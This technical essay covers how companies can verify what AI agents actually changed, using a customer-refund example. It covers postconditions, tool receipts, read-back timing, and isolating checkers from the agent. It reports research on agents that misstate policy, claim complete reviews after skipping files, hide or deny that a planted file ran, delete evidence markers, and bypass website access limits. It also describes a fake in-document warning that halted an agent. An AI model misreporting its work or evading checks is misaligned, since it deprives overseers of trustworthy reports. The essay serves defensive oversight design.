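*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on ServiceNow, a widely used platform for running IT departments. The benchmark has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In the paper's main example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment leaves the employee with more than three items, so a workflow lowers their security clearance by one level. This triggers a second workflow, which removes equipment that requires a higher clearance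 than the employee now has. The agent receives two success responses and no sign that anything else happened.

The team gave four models 50 tasks designed around traps of this kind. They measured how often a model reached the goal and how often it did so without breaking a constraint such as "a user should not have more than three active incidents". Each model did the tasks once with ordinary tool responses and once with a log of every change to the database.

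| Model | Goal reached, tool responses only | Of which no constraint broken | Goal reached, with change log | Of which no constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

All percentages are shares of the 50 tasks, so 2% is a single task. With tool responses only, the four models together reached the goal 59 times and broke a constraint in 49 of those runs. A postcondition that tested only the goal would have passed all 59. The tasks were designed as traps and the models date from late 2025, so the proportion is a weak guide to ordinary work today. Still, a goal-only condition can miss many broken constraints when the software reacts to the agent.

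Listing the automatic changes in advance is hard too. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a single call produced 88 logged changes in four tables. Their logs also left out system tables, because some actions cause hundreds of changes there that mean nothing to a user. They asked models to predict the logged changes from the actions. The overlap, measured as the changes both predicted and real divided by all changes predicted or real, averaged 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models got the complete list right 5–9% of the time on average.

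An author can find most routine changes by running the action in a test copy of the system and looking at what changed. Some of these changes belong in the assertions and others on the ignore list, but the check will miss any damage to an ignored field. For example, if an author ignores the clearance field because workflows keep adjusting it, the check won't catch the employee's lost clearance.

Writing the constraint itself as a clause about S′ is often easier, because the author doesn't have to predict the chain of events that could violate it. For example, "Nobody holds equipment that requires a higher clearance than they have" can be tested whichever workflow caused the problem.

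The refund example has a similar problem if the support desk automatically emails customers when a ticket closes and that message mentions the refund. The agent has already sent its own email, so the customer gets two. A check for exactly one email catches the duplicate only if it runs again after the ticket closes and its query also covers mail from the support desk.

### Who should write it

The developer of a refund tool knows which fields the tool changes and can write a postcondition requiring every future call to raise the refunded total by the amount requested. But the developer can't know how much a particular customer is owed. If a customer is owed $120 and the agent requests $210, a $210 refund meets the developer's condition even though it is $90 too much.

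Conditions of this general kind helped ToolGate, which has a contract for every tool. Liu and colleagues tested it on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks that use real-world tools. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0%, but it fell to 52.5% without the preconditions and to 46.2% without the postconditions. The postconditions rejected 11.8% of all attempted calls, and more than half of those rejections were for empty results.

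Such results don't show that ToolGate verifies side effects, because its postconditions test what the tool returns, not S′. This is enough for a search tool, which only produces a result. For a refund tool, a developer could adapt ToolGate to test the outside state by adding a separate query tool and writing the postcondition to check what the query returns.

The support manager who asked for the refund knows the amount and the customer, but probably not the provider's field names, and is unlikely to think of duplicate requests. Staff also can't write six clauses for each of several thousand refunds. With the template, an engineer writes the clauses once, and the manager or the order system supplies the values for each refund.

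For unusual requests with no template, a language model can draft the condition. The draft should come from a separate model call that isn't given the agent's plan. *SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin et al., 2026) does this for simulated laboratory robots. One model turns a written laboratory procedure into a list of steps and objects. A second plans the robot's movements for each step, and a third writes the condition that must hold when the step is finished. The third model is given the steps, the simulated laboratory and a library of permitted tests, but not the movements, so it can't derive the definition of success from what the robot is about to do.

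This separation is limited because both models work from the same list of steps. If the first model misreads the procedure, the plan and the condition will agree but both be wrong. The equivalent in the refund case would be one model reading the complaint and passing "refund $210" to both the agent and whoever writes the condition. Qin and colleagues partly guard against this by having another model compare images of the run with the original procedure.

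They also audited 100 generated tasks. Of these, 58 passed every check at the first attempt, 23 passed after automatic repairs, and people corrected the remaining 19, typically in one or two minutes each. The results cover whole tasks, so some of the 42 initial failures came from the robot or the scene rather than a wrong condition. A condition that was too loose could also have passed, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 58 had good conditions.

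The ServiceNow predictions suggest that model-written conditions are likely to be weakest when they are closed-world. A model that can't foresee most of a system's automatic changes will struggle to write such a condition, though it may still describe the intended change correctly. Agent-Diff used Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro to draft tasks and assertions, and people then reviewed the assertions and the ignore list for each task. A company could do the same for templates, where one review covers thousands of refunds. It should also test a condition on deliberately faulty data before relying on it.

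### What a correct end state can hide

Suppose the company requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before making a refund. The agent skips this step, and the caller happens to be the customer. All six clauses still hold, because S and S′ would be the same if the agent had followed the rule.

Cao and colleagues measured how often successful runs have problems of this sort. They took runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that τ-bench had scored as successes, and had a language model judge each on six further points. Four concerned the agent's integrity: whether it acted within policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, and made claims that matched its actions. The other two were whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed on at least one point. In the retail tasks, GPT-5's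 success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%.

The judge was GPT-5, so it also graded its own runs. People checked all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94–95% of them, so false alarms seem rare, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

Many of the violations were wrong statements, so "broken procedure" is a slightly misleading name for the result. In the airline runs, misstatements of policy or data made up roughly 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. Actions that broke policy made up between 24% and 35%. A condition on the payment record can't detect either kind, but hearing the wrong refund policy is a different problem for a customer than having the agent change their account without permission.

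Newer agents still have the problem. *BABA-Bench* (2026), published in October, tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 (28%) they broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 of the 254, they lacked a necessary permission. Across all runs, most permission failures concerned the patient's consent, and the most common was exchanging patient information without it.

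Such figures depend heavily on the choice of rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on tau2-bench, and found violations in 48 of them. But across all the runs studied, the most common violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the instructions forbade but which isn't necessarily harmful.

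Some procedural rules can become part of the postcondition if following them leaves a record. For example, the company could have each identity check create an entry in the support desk's database, then add a clause requiring that the entry exists and is older than the refund. Consent to share medical information can work the same way. The agent must not be able to create the entry by itself, or the entry is only another of its reports. Reading or disclosing data is harder to cover because it may change nothing in the system of record and appear only in an access log or the transcript.

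### Systems that the condition doesn't name

The Philadelphia tip shows a different gap in postconditions. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. A postcondition for such a task might have covered the page and the model's output, but nobody would have thought to include a police department's tip records.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but a postcondition that checked only whether the task produced the right result could have missed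 all of these actions.

The company has to close this gap by limiting the agent's access, because an agent with an open web browser might affect more systems than preservation clauses could practically list. A refund agent whose harness offers only three tools can change data in only three systems, and the condition can name all of them. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

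If an agent does need a browser, the harness can send all its traffic through a program that logs every address to which the agent submits data. The company can then add a clause to the postcondition requiring that the log contain no submissions to addresses outside an approved list. If this check fails, the company won't know what happened on the unexpected website, but it will know which website's owner to contact.

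## Which system to ask, and who should ask it

A $120 refund leaves traces in the agent's closing message, the harness's log, the support desk, the payment provider's records and eventually the customer's bank statement. These can disagree, so whoever writes the condition must choose which one to query. The most useful general advice on this choice comes from computer network design.

### The end-to-end argument

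Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that only the applications at the two ends of a communication system can fully provide certain guarantees. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A program on A reads the file from disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where another program collects the data and writes it to disk.

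The file can be damaged at any stage. A's disk may return wrong data, a program may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may briefly fail, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash halfway. Guarding each stage separately would require every program along the way to be correct, including those the designer didn't write.

Saltzer and colleagues instead recommend checking the file at the end. The file is stored with a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. After writing the file, B reads it back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. A declares success only if the result matches the original checksum, and otherwise starts again.

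This check would still be necessary on a perfectly reliable network, because network errors are only one of the threats. A network at MIT checked every packet as it travelled between gateways, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers who assumed the network was reliable had repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through it, and the owners of the damaged files had to correct them by hand from old listings.

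A refund request also passes along a chain, from the model to the harness, the network and the provider, and success at one link doesn't guarantee success at the next. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every message it delivered to a destination computer. These acknowledgments were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could confirm whether it had.

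Earlier checks can still save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only about 37% of the time, so a sender that checks only whole files will often have to start again. Similarly, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time gets all 20 right about 82% of the time, so it makes sense to check each action before starting the next.

It isn't always obvious where the end is. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, defines the ends as the points where information originates and where it is finally used. For the refund, the far end is the customer's bank account. Moors also explains that most programs don't read a transferred file back from disk because the check takes effort and faults inside one's own computer are rare, so programmers choose to trust the computer. A company trusts the provider and the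 bank in the same way when it assumes that a completed refund will reach the customer.

### Accepted, done and received

Payment providers' documentation shows the limits of that trust. According to Adyen's *Refund* guide, the response to a refund request has the status "received", which means only that Adyen has the request. Adyen reports later events through webhooks, which are messages it sends to the company's server. A REFUND webhook with "success: true" means that Adyen has validated the request and passed it to the card scheme, which can still reject the refund a few days later. With bank transfers and some other payment methods, the money can also come back after the refund, for instance because the customer's account is no longer valid.

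Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes similar delays. Customers see a refund as a credit about 5–10 business days after the company issues it. If the customer's bank can't process the refund, the bank can take up to 30 days to return the money to Stripe. The refund's status then changes to "failed", and the company has to find another way to pay the customer.

A refund is *accepted* when the provider has taken the request, *done* when the provider's record lists it as complete, and *received* when the customer has the money. (Adyen's status "received" means *accepted* here.) The refund condition can establish after ten minutes that the refund is done, and the agent's email shouldn't claim more than that. The email can say "We've issued a refund of $120, which should reach you within about ten business days," but not "The money is in your account." The company also needs a program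 that listens for failure notices long after the agent has finished.

A customer can also be paid twice even when the refund record is correct. Stripe warns that with some bank debits, the customer's bank may open a dispute while the company is issuing a refund, so the customer may be credited for both. If the provider records disputes separately, the refunded total on ch_81 will still have risen by only $120. A company that accepts such payments should add a clause requiring that the charge has no dispute.

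### What each piece of evidence proves

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The provider's ledger is its own record of charges and refunds.

| Evidence | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | The agent wrote this message | Anything about the refund |
| "200 OK" | The server answered that the request succeeded | The provider may only have accepted the refund, or completed part of it |
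| Signed record of the call | The harness sent this request and got this response | The response may be false, or somebody may have cancelled the refund since |
| Search index or replica | A copy of the data contained the refund | The copy may be out of date or lack some fields |
| Provider's ledger | The refund is done | The bank may still return the money |
| Customer's bank | The customer has received the money | Very little, but the company can't query it |

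A 200 status code is weak evidence that an action succeeded, partly because its meaning depends on the request. MDN's web developer reference *HTTP response status codes* explains that the response body describes the result of a POST request, which is usually used to create something. A harness that checks only the code could miss a refund status of "pending" in the body.

The order also depends on what the evidence shows. A replica that contains the refund is good evidence that the provider recorded it, but a replica without the refund may not have updated yet.

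Agreement among several weak sources isn't strong evidence if they share an origin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where three sources agreed but added no independent evidence, because all three came from the same failed attempt. In the refund case, a ticket note, a sales record and a weekly report could all repeat the agent's closing message.

How a program reads the right system matters too. An agent with a browser might take a screenshot of the provider's dashboard instead of querying the refund record. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, a Salesforce paper on agents that operate desktop computers, explain why this is risky. If *f* turns stored data into an image, there can be two different states with

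f(s₁) = f(s₂)

A model cannot tell these states apart from the image alone, however well it reads screens. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain that number or a formula. A screenshot of the dashboard could leave out a second refund further down the page, while a query for all refunds on ch_81 would return both.

### Tool receipts

A harness can keep its own record of each tool call and compare the agent's claims with it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, calls such a record a receipt. Basu's system, NabaOS, works in six steps:

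1. The user makes a request.
2. The harness runs the tool call and creates a receipt. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts such as amounts, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The harness then signs the receipt with a secret key.
3. The harness gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
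4. The model writes its answer. It labels each claim as, for example, a direct result or an inference, and cites a receipt.
5. A program looks up the receipt, checks its signature, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
6. The user sees the answer with a rating of how well the receipts support it.

Without the key, the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a false claim.

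| False claim | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| The agent claims a tool found nothing when it returned results | 91.3% |
| The agent misstates a fact from the output | 89.1% |
| The agent misstates the number of results | 87.6% |
| The agent presents an inference as a direct result | 82.3% |
| The agent cites a web page it never fetched | 78.4% |

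Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the correct answers. The next best method detected 68%, with 10% false alarms. But the 91% looks slightly too high, because the six rates in the table average 87% and each type of false claim had the same number of scenarios. The test also used artificially inserted false claims, and real ones may be subtler.

The design also has a small gap. Basu says the signature protects the number of results, but the printed formula leaves out that field and the extracted facts. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change "1 refund" to "2 refunds" without invalidating the signature. A developer who builds receipts should sign every field. If the agent cannot alter the harness's records, though, an ordinary log works nearly as well as a signed one.

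A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. Suppose the agent refunded $120 to another customer this morning and cites that receipt for ticket T-52. The signature is valid and the amount matches. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent such swaps by calculating one hash over everything that belongs together. In simplified form:

J = H(c, p, R, E, m)

H is the hash function, c is the claim, p is its exact position in the agent's output, R is the cited evidence, E is the sequence of events that led to the answer, and m identifies the run and the version of the source. Moving a claim or a receipt to another run changes an input, so the recalculated hash no longer matches J.

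This method caught 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate swaps. When Hu and colleagues moved claims between receipts, it caught 99%, while a citation with a separate log caught 18%. Adding a shared run number to the citation and log raised the 18% to only 23%. Creating and checking the records took about two milliseconds per run. The researchers tested cited documents rather than payments, and they assumed that the program recording the events was trustworthy.

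A matching hash doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. Hu and colleagues also tried a simple rule that accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the evidence. It accepted all 16 claims they designed to mislead it. The rule would accept "The refund succeeded" even if the evidence were "The refund failed".

Even a perfect receipt proves only that a call took place and returned a certain output. Stripe lets staff cancel some card refunds for a short time after issuing them. If a colleague cancels the $120 refund five minutes later, the receipt remains valid and the agent's claim still matches it, but the customer won't get the money. Receipts can expose an agent that skipped the refund or misread an error. To find out whether the refund still stands, the company has to query the provider, using the refund's identifier from the receipt.

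### Effects that nobody can query

For some actions, the company can't query any record that confirms the intended result. The email service can confirm that it sent one message to the right address, but not that the customer saw it. Some services also report a delivery event when the recipient's mail server accepts a message. This is better evidence, but it resembles the ARPANET's acknowledgement, since the message may still end up in a spam folder. As Moors points out, mail servers can drop messages, so the sender may need confirmation from the human recipient.

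A delivery event is probably enough for an ordinary refund email. If the message tells customers they must act by Friday or lose their accounts, the company can ask for a reply or a click on a link, and have a person phone those who don't respond.

A customer can also confirm what the company can't look up, such as whether a refund has reached their bank account. Stripe can often supply a reference number for a refund, although the number may take up to seven business days to arrive. A customer who hasn't seen the $120 can give their bank this number and ask where the money is.

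Physical actions need to be verified by measurement. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software system for robots, describes a robot that tries to pick up a cup but closes its gripper on empty air. The controller records that the arm followed its planned path, and the planner records that every tool call returned without an error, but the cup is still on the table. The system therefore judges success by evidence collected during the task, such as observations of the surroundings, instead of the controller's return code.

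One sensor may not be enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a laboratory sensor can report a plausible number after a calibration fault. A second sensor helps if it is likely to fail for different reasons. A camera and a scale would make a good pair for the cup. Two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference would give the same wrong temperature.

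When checking every refund is too expensive, staff can check a random sample. If they contact 300 randomly chosen customers and all of them have received their refunds, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of refunds go missing. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no missing refund among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) Sampling estimates how often refunds go missing, but it doesn't help customers outside the sample whose refunds are missing.

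For a risky submission that the sender can't look up later, like the police tip in Philadelphia, the agent can prepare the form and leave a person to send it. The person can't verify the effect afterwards either, but can catch mistakes before sending the form.

### Who should run the check

The agent is the easiest choice to begin with because it already has the customer's request and the tools, and it can correct a mistake at once. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested agents from three model families while changing only the tools' interface. When the interface let the agent test a postcondition, the rate of incorrect final claims fell by 27.8 percentage points. The benefit varied greatly between models, so a company can't assume its agent would improve as much.

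But an agent can also misreport its checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were meant to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, so about 54% of all runs had an undisclosed gap. In another test it cites, agents flagged an explicit error from a faulty tool in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A $210 refund that should have been $120 is a plausible wrong value.

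The harness can run the same query after every refund, whatever the agent writes. It already has the baseline and the filled-in condition, and comparing a few fields takes almost no compute. But the check may share a fault with the action. If the harness has the wrong customer number, it will pass that number to both the agent and the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case in its author's own system where a controlling program gave several agents the wrong version of a project to work on. A separate, mechanical guard blocked one of the resulting changes, though other work had already begun.

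A separate service can avoid some of these shared faults. In *StateAct*, a second model checks the result when the main agent says it has finished. The checker receives only the original task and access to the computer, not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident account can't influence it. It must find the result itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The file in the downloads folder was complete, but the checker found only eight events in the calendar.

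The same checker did badly when the result was in the right place but had a wrong value. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect tasks that reached it. This somewhat understates its usefulness, because the 76 exclude tasks that the agent fixed after a rejection and then completed perfectly. Independence is of limited use to a checker that has to work out the right answer itself. *StateAct* didn't give the checker the expected values, but a refund checker can have them because someone has already written down $120 and ch_81.

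For refunds, the harness can reasonably start a small separate program after each action to check the result. The program gets the condition from the template and the order record, not from the agent, and runs its own query. This takes more work than a check inside the harness, because someone has to maintain another program and another set of credentials. For ticket labels, a check inside the harness is usually enough. In either case, the agent can also run its own checks, which may avoid a retry, but the company shouldn't rely on them to decide whether the action succeeded.

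*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also recommends stating what a check covered and where, separately from how confident the checker is. A reviewer can learn much more from "Refunds on ch_81, queried at the provider at 14:12" than from "verified".

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

A checker should be able to read but not write. Mansoor and colleagues require this so that a program can repeat a check without causing new side effects. The best way to enforce this is through credentials. If the provider offers keys with limited permissions, the checker can have one that lets it read charges and refunds but not create them.

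Telling a checker not to change anything is a weaker safeguard than denying it write access. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that agents often choose a tool with more privileges than they need, especially after a temporary failure. The checker in *StateAct* can't make changes with the file editor, but it still has a command line, which can normally alter files too.

The agent must also be unable to change the checker's code, its settings or the address it queries. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, show how the wrong code can run on a shared computer. They gave agents a routine data task in a folder containing a planted file with the same name as a trusted software component. Depending on where the agent started its program, the computer could load the planted file instead. If loaded, the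 file wrote a harmless but unauthorised marker to disk. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

The planted file ran in 62 of 90 trials with 15 models. In 49 of those 62, the agent finished without mentioning the problem. In three final reports, including one from a trial in which the monitor had recorded 19 runs, the agent wrote that the file had never run.

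The final state of the folder was sometimes misleading as well. In six trials the agent deleted the marker and in four it was overwritten by the agent, so someone who looked for the marker afterwards would have missed that the file had run. In another trial, the file never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been. The outside monitor's history showed what had happened in all of these cases. The environment was small and artificial, and each model had only six trials, so 62 in 90 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

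A refund checker that started in the agent's folder could load a planted file in the same way. The checker should run on a separate machine, or at least from a folder the agent can't write to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model in the study that never triggered the planted file, and it consistently ran its programs from outside the folder.

As the overwritten markers also show, comparing S with S′ can miss changes that are later overwritten. If an agent changes a customer's address, sends a parcel and then restores the old address, the customer's record looks the same before and after. If the service offers a log of changes that the agent can't edit, the checker can read it along with the current record to see what happened.

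Finally, the checker should treat any text it reads as data, never as instructions. A ticket may contain a customer's message such as "This refund has already been verified". This sentence doesn't affect a program that compares the amount, currency and charge, but it might affect a language model. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a run in which an agent stopped work because it treated a fake warning inside a document as authoritative. In another run, the text carried a label saying it was unverified, and the agent checked the document's official metadata, found that the document was approved and unrestricted, and carried on. If the checker has to use a model to interpret free text, it can label that text as unverified and take the refund's amount and status only from the provider's fields.

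## Reading the record and acting on the answer

Suppose the checker queries the provider five seconds after the refund request and finds no refund on ch_81. The refund may have failed, or the provider may have made it but not yet included it in query results. If the harness treats the refund as failed and resends the request, the customer may receive $240. If it treats the refund as successful, the agent may email the customer about a refund that doesn't exist.

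### Three verdicts

A check that can only pass or fail requires one of those assumptions. The third verdict, *undetermined*, means that the evidence so far fits both success and failure. It also applies when the read-back fails, because a failed query is no evidence about the refund. This can happen when the provider returns an error or the checker's access key has expired.

Each clause of the refund condition needs its own verdict, because the clauses become certain at different times. One sighting proves that the refund exists, but the count stays open while a duplicate could still be hidden. The program can combine the clauses like this:

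- If any clause is not met, the condition is not met.
- If every clause is met, the condition is met.
- Otherwise, the condition is undetermined.

One failed clause is enough to stop the agent, even while the program is still waiting for the others.

### Why a query can miss a real refund

Large services store several copies of their data, and a change takes time to reach all of them. *Eventually Consistent* (Werner Vogels, All Things Distributed, 2008) defines the main terms. With *strong consistency*, every read after a completed update returns the new value. With *eventual consistency*, the service guarantees only that if there are no further updates to the record, all reads will eventually return the last value. Until then, one read may return the new value and the next may return the old one. The delay between a change and its appearance in query results is called *visibility lag*.

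Whether a read can miss a completed update depends on three numbers. Suppose the service keeps N copies, treats a write as complete once W of them have confirmed it, and consults R of them for each read. A read always reaches at least one up-to-date copy if

W + R > N

With three copies, W = 2 and R = 2, the copies written and the copies read must overlap. If W and R are both 1, the read may go to one of the two copies that don't have the refund yet. A company usually can't see these numbers for its payment provider, so it has to rely on the provider's documentation.

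Some services offer a weaker guarantee called read-your-writes, under which a program's reads always include its own earlier changes. This may not help an independent checker, because a different program sent the refund. Moving the check out of the harness protects it from shared faults, but the check can lose this guarantee.

A refund can also seem to disappear. If the checker sees it after 5 seconds but not after 15, the second read may have reached an older copy, or a colleague may have cancelled the refund in between. The checker should treat the cause as undetermined until the lag has passed.

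### What services promise now

Amazon's file-storage service S3 was eventually consistent for its first fourteen years. InfoQ (2020) reported that S3 switched to strong consistency that December, so older advice about waiting before reading from it is out of date. Other services still have a lag whose length depends on the query.

The table below uses the companies' own documentation. AWS describes S3, and it describes its database DynamoDB in *Consistency Model* and *Using Global Secondary Indexes to create an eventually consistent replica in DynamoDB*. Stripe describes payment records in *Search* and *Search charges*, and it also documents its reporting tool Sigma. Chargebee describes its subscription-billing service in *Read consistency*.

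| Service | Query | Documented lag |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | Read a file or list files | None |
| DynamoDB | Default read | Usually under a second |
| DynamoDB | Strongly consistent read, on request | None |
| DynamoDB | Read from a global secondary index | Short, but always present |
| Stripe | List records | Not subject to the search delay |
| Stripe | Search records | Under a minute, but up to an hour in an outage |
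| Stripe | Query Sigma | About three hours |
| Chargebee | Retrieve one record | None |
| Chargebee | List records | Short, with no figure given |

Stripe recommends using its list queries to check a recent change, while Chargebee warns against using its own for that purpose. A developer used to checking changes this way on Stripe could get wrong answers on Chargebee.

The refund condition is hard to check in a service like Chargebee because the list of all refunds, which can reveal a duplicate, may be out of date. Retrieving a single refund by its identifier has no lag, but it can't show whether a second refund exists. If the provider stores the refunded total on the charge, the checker can retrieve ch_81 and compare that total with the baseline. A rise of $240 would reveal the duplicate.

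Waiting doesn't help if the query has the wrong filter. In Stripe's search, "refunded: true" finds only fully refunded charges, and "refunded: false" includes partly refunded ones. After a correct $120 refund, the $300 charge ch_81 would still match "refunded: false", and a checker that treated this as "no refund" would be wrong. Before relying on a query, a developer can check whether it finds an old partial refund.

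### A polling schedule for the refund

A missing effect counts as "not met" only after the lag has passed. More exactly, let *e* be the latest time at which the request could have taken effect, and let λ be the longest visibility lag. A read that finds nothing at time *t* supports "not met" only if

t > e + λ

Suppose the provider responds that the refund is complete, and the harness starts its clock at that moment, so *e* = 0. The provider documents a query lag of 120 seconds. The checker reads at 5, 15, 45 and 130 seconds. The last read comes ten seconds after the lag ends, to allow for slow connections and small differences between clocks.

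| Read at | No refund visible | One correct refund visible | Wrong amount or two refunds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Undetermined | The refund exists, but a duplicate may be hidden | Not met |
| 15 seconds | Undetermined | As above | Not met |
| 45 seconds | Undetermined, and worth logging as unusual | As above | Not met |
| 130 seconds | Not met | Met, if the other clauses hold | Not met |

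The early reads can't produce a final "met", but they can catch a wrong amount quickly. This is useful because some providers let staff cancel a refund only for a short time.

Waiting until 130 seconds can prevent duplicate refunds, even if nearly all refunds appear much sooner. Suppose that 1% of the provider's success responses are false, and that 99% of real refunds are visible within 45 seconds. Of 10,000 reported refunds, 100 don't exist, and 99 of the 9,900 real ones are still invisible at 45 seconds. So about half of the refunds missing at 45 seconds are real, and a harness that retried all of them could pay 99 customers twice.

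The actual lag can exceed the documented one. Vogels notes that the maximum can be calculated only if no failures occur, and Stripe's search can fall an hour behind during an outage. If the provider offers a query with no lag, the checker should use it to confirm a "not met" verdict before the company moves more money because of that verdict. The checker may as well use that query from the start, and would then rarely need to poll.

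Polling is still necessary when the refund takes time. If the provider returns "pending", the refund may not take effect for several minutes, so the refund condition has a ten-minute deadline. If no response arrives, the harness can't determine *e*, because the request may still be in flight.

### Partial effects and other people's changes

Sometimes the records still disagree after the lag has passed. The provider might list a complete $120 refund while the total on ch_81 remains $0, which meets the values clause but not the total clause. Another refund could make the total look right while paying the customer twice, so the company should ask the provider which record is correct.

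Someone else may also have changed the records after the harness saved the baseline. If a colleague gives the customer a $50 goodwill refund after that, the total clause fails, as it should. The harness's label then acts as an *operation identifier*, which ties a change to the request that caused it. Without the label, an automatic repair might try to take back the colleague's $50.

Version numbers help with records that carry no label. Suppose the support desk gives every ticket a version number that rises by one with each change, and T-52 was at version 7 in the baseline. If a read returns version 6, the copy is out of date and the checker should discard it. Version 8 means the ticket has changed once since the baseline, which is what closing it should produce. Version 9 means the ticket has changed twice, even if its status looks right.

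A version number can also prevent a conflict if the service accepts requests such as "close this ticket only if it is still at version 7". *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar safeguard. Several agents worked on the same retail order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. When the agents called a real language model between reading and writing, three conflicting changes per run went through with four agents, and seven with eight. Locking the order during each read and write made no difference, because the lock was released while the agent was deciding what to do. Checking again before writing, and rejecting any change based on outdated data, reduced the conflicts to zero. This check rejected three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight.

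### What to do after each verdict

Suppose the task has reached the point where the refund should be complete and the email is ready to send.

| Verdict | What the record contains | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Met | One $120 refund on ch_81 | Releases the email, and logs the refund's identifier and the time of the read |
| Undetermined | No refund visible after 45 seconds | Holds the email and reads again |
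| Not met | No refund visible after the lag has passed | Holds the email, and retries if the first request can no longer take effect |
| Not met | Two refunds of $120 | Holds the email, and cancels one refund if the provider still allows it |
| Not met | A $50 refund with no label | Holds the email and passes the case to a person |

An undetermined verdict doesn't have to stop the whole task. The agent can still draft the email or look up the customer's next delivery, since neither depends on the refund. It must not send the email or close the ticket. At the ten-minute deadline, the harness should pass the case to a person instead of choosing a verdict.

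If only part of the task is missing, the harness should repair only that part. Suppose it crashes after the refund but before the email. Rerunning the whole task risks a second refund. A safer program checks all three facts, finds the refund complete and the email missing, and sends only the email. The repair is a new action, so it needs its own read-back.

When the agent has done too much, the company may need *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first but rarely reverses it perfectly. If the customer has already received $240, taking back $120 means charging their card again, which may require their consent. The customer may also have spent the money. It makes sense to let the harness cancel a recent duplicate automatically but require a person's approval before it charges anyone.

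When a person takes over a case, a useful handover contains the baseline, the result and time of each read, and the clause that failed. If it contained only "Refund failed", the person would have to repeat the whole investigation.

### Holding effects until a check passes

The agent sends the email after the refund because a sent email can't be recalled. Several research systems apply this idea to whole tasks. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) borrows the database concept of a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. Under this design, an agent's effects should become visible only if the required operations succeed and the postconditions hold. Otherwise, the system undoes or compensates for whatever it can. The paper's prototype, which analyses data, uses errors, the model's confidence and another round of model feedback to decide whether a step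 succeeded. For refunds, a company would need to replace those signals with a query to the provider.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built such a system around the point where the harness carries out tool calls. It works in four steps:

1. The agent makes a tool call, and Cordon attaches it to the current task.
2. Changes to local files go into a temporary copy. Messages and other outside actions go into an *outbox*, which holds them without sending them.
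3. Cordon examines the waiting changes together, including which earlier results each one used.
4. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both.

The commit rule for step 4 is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

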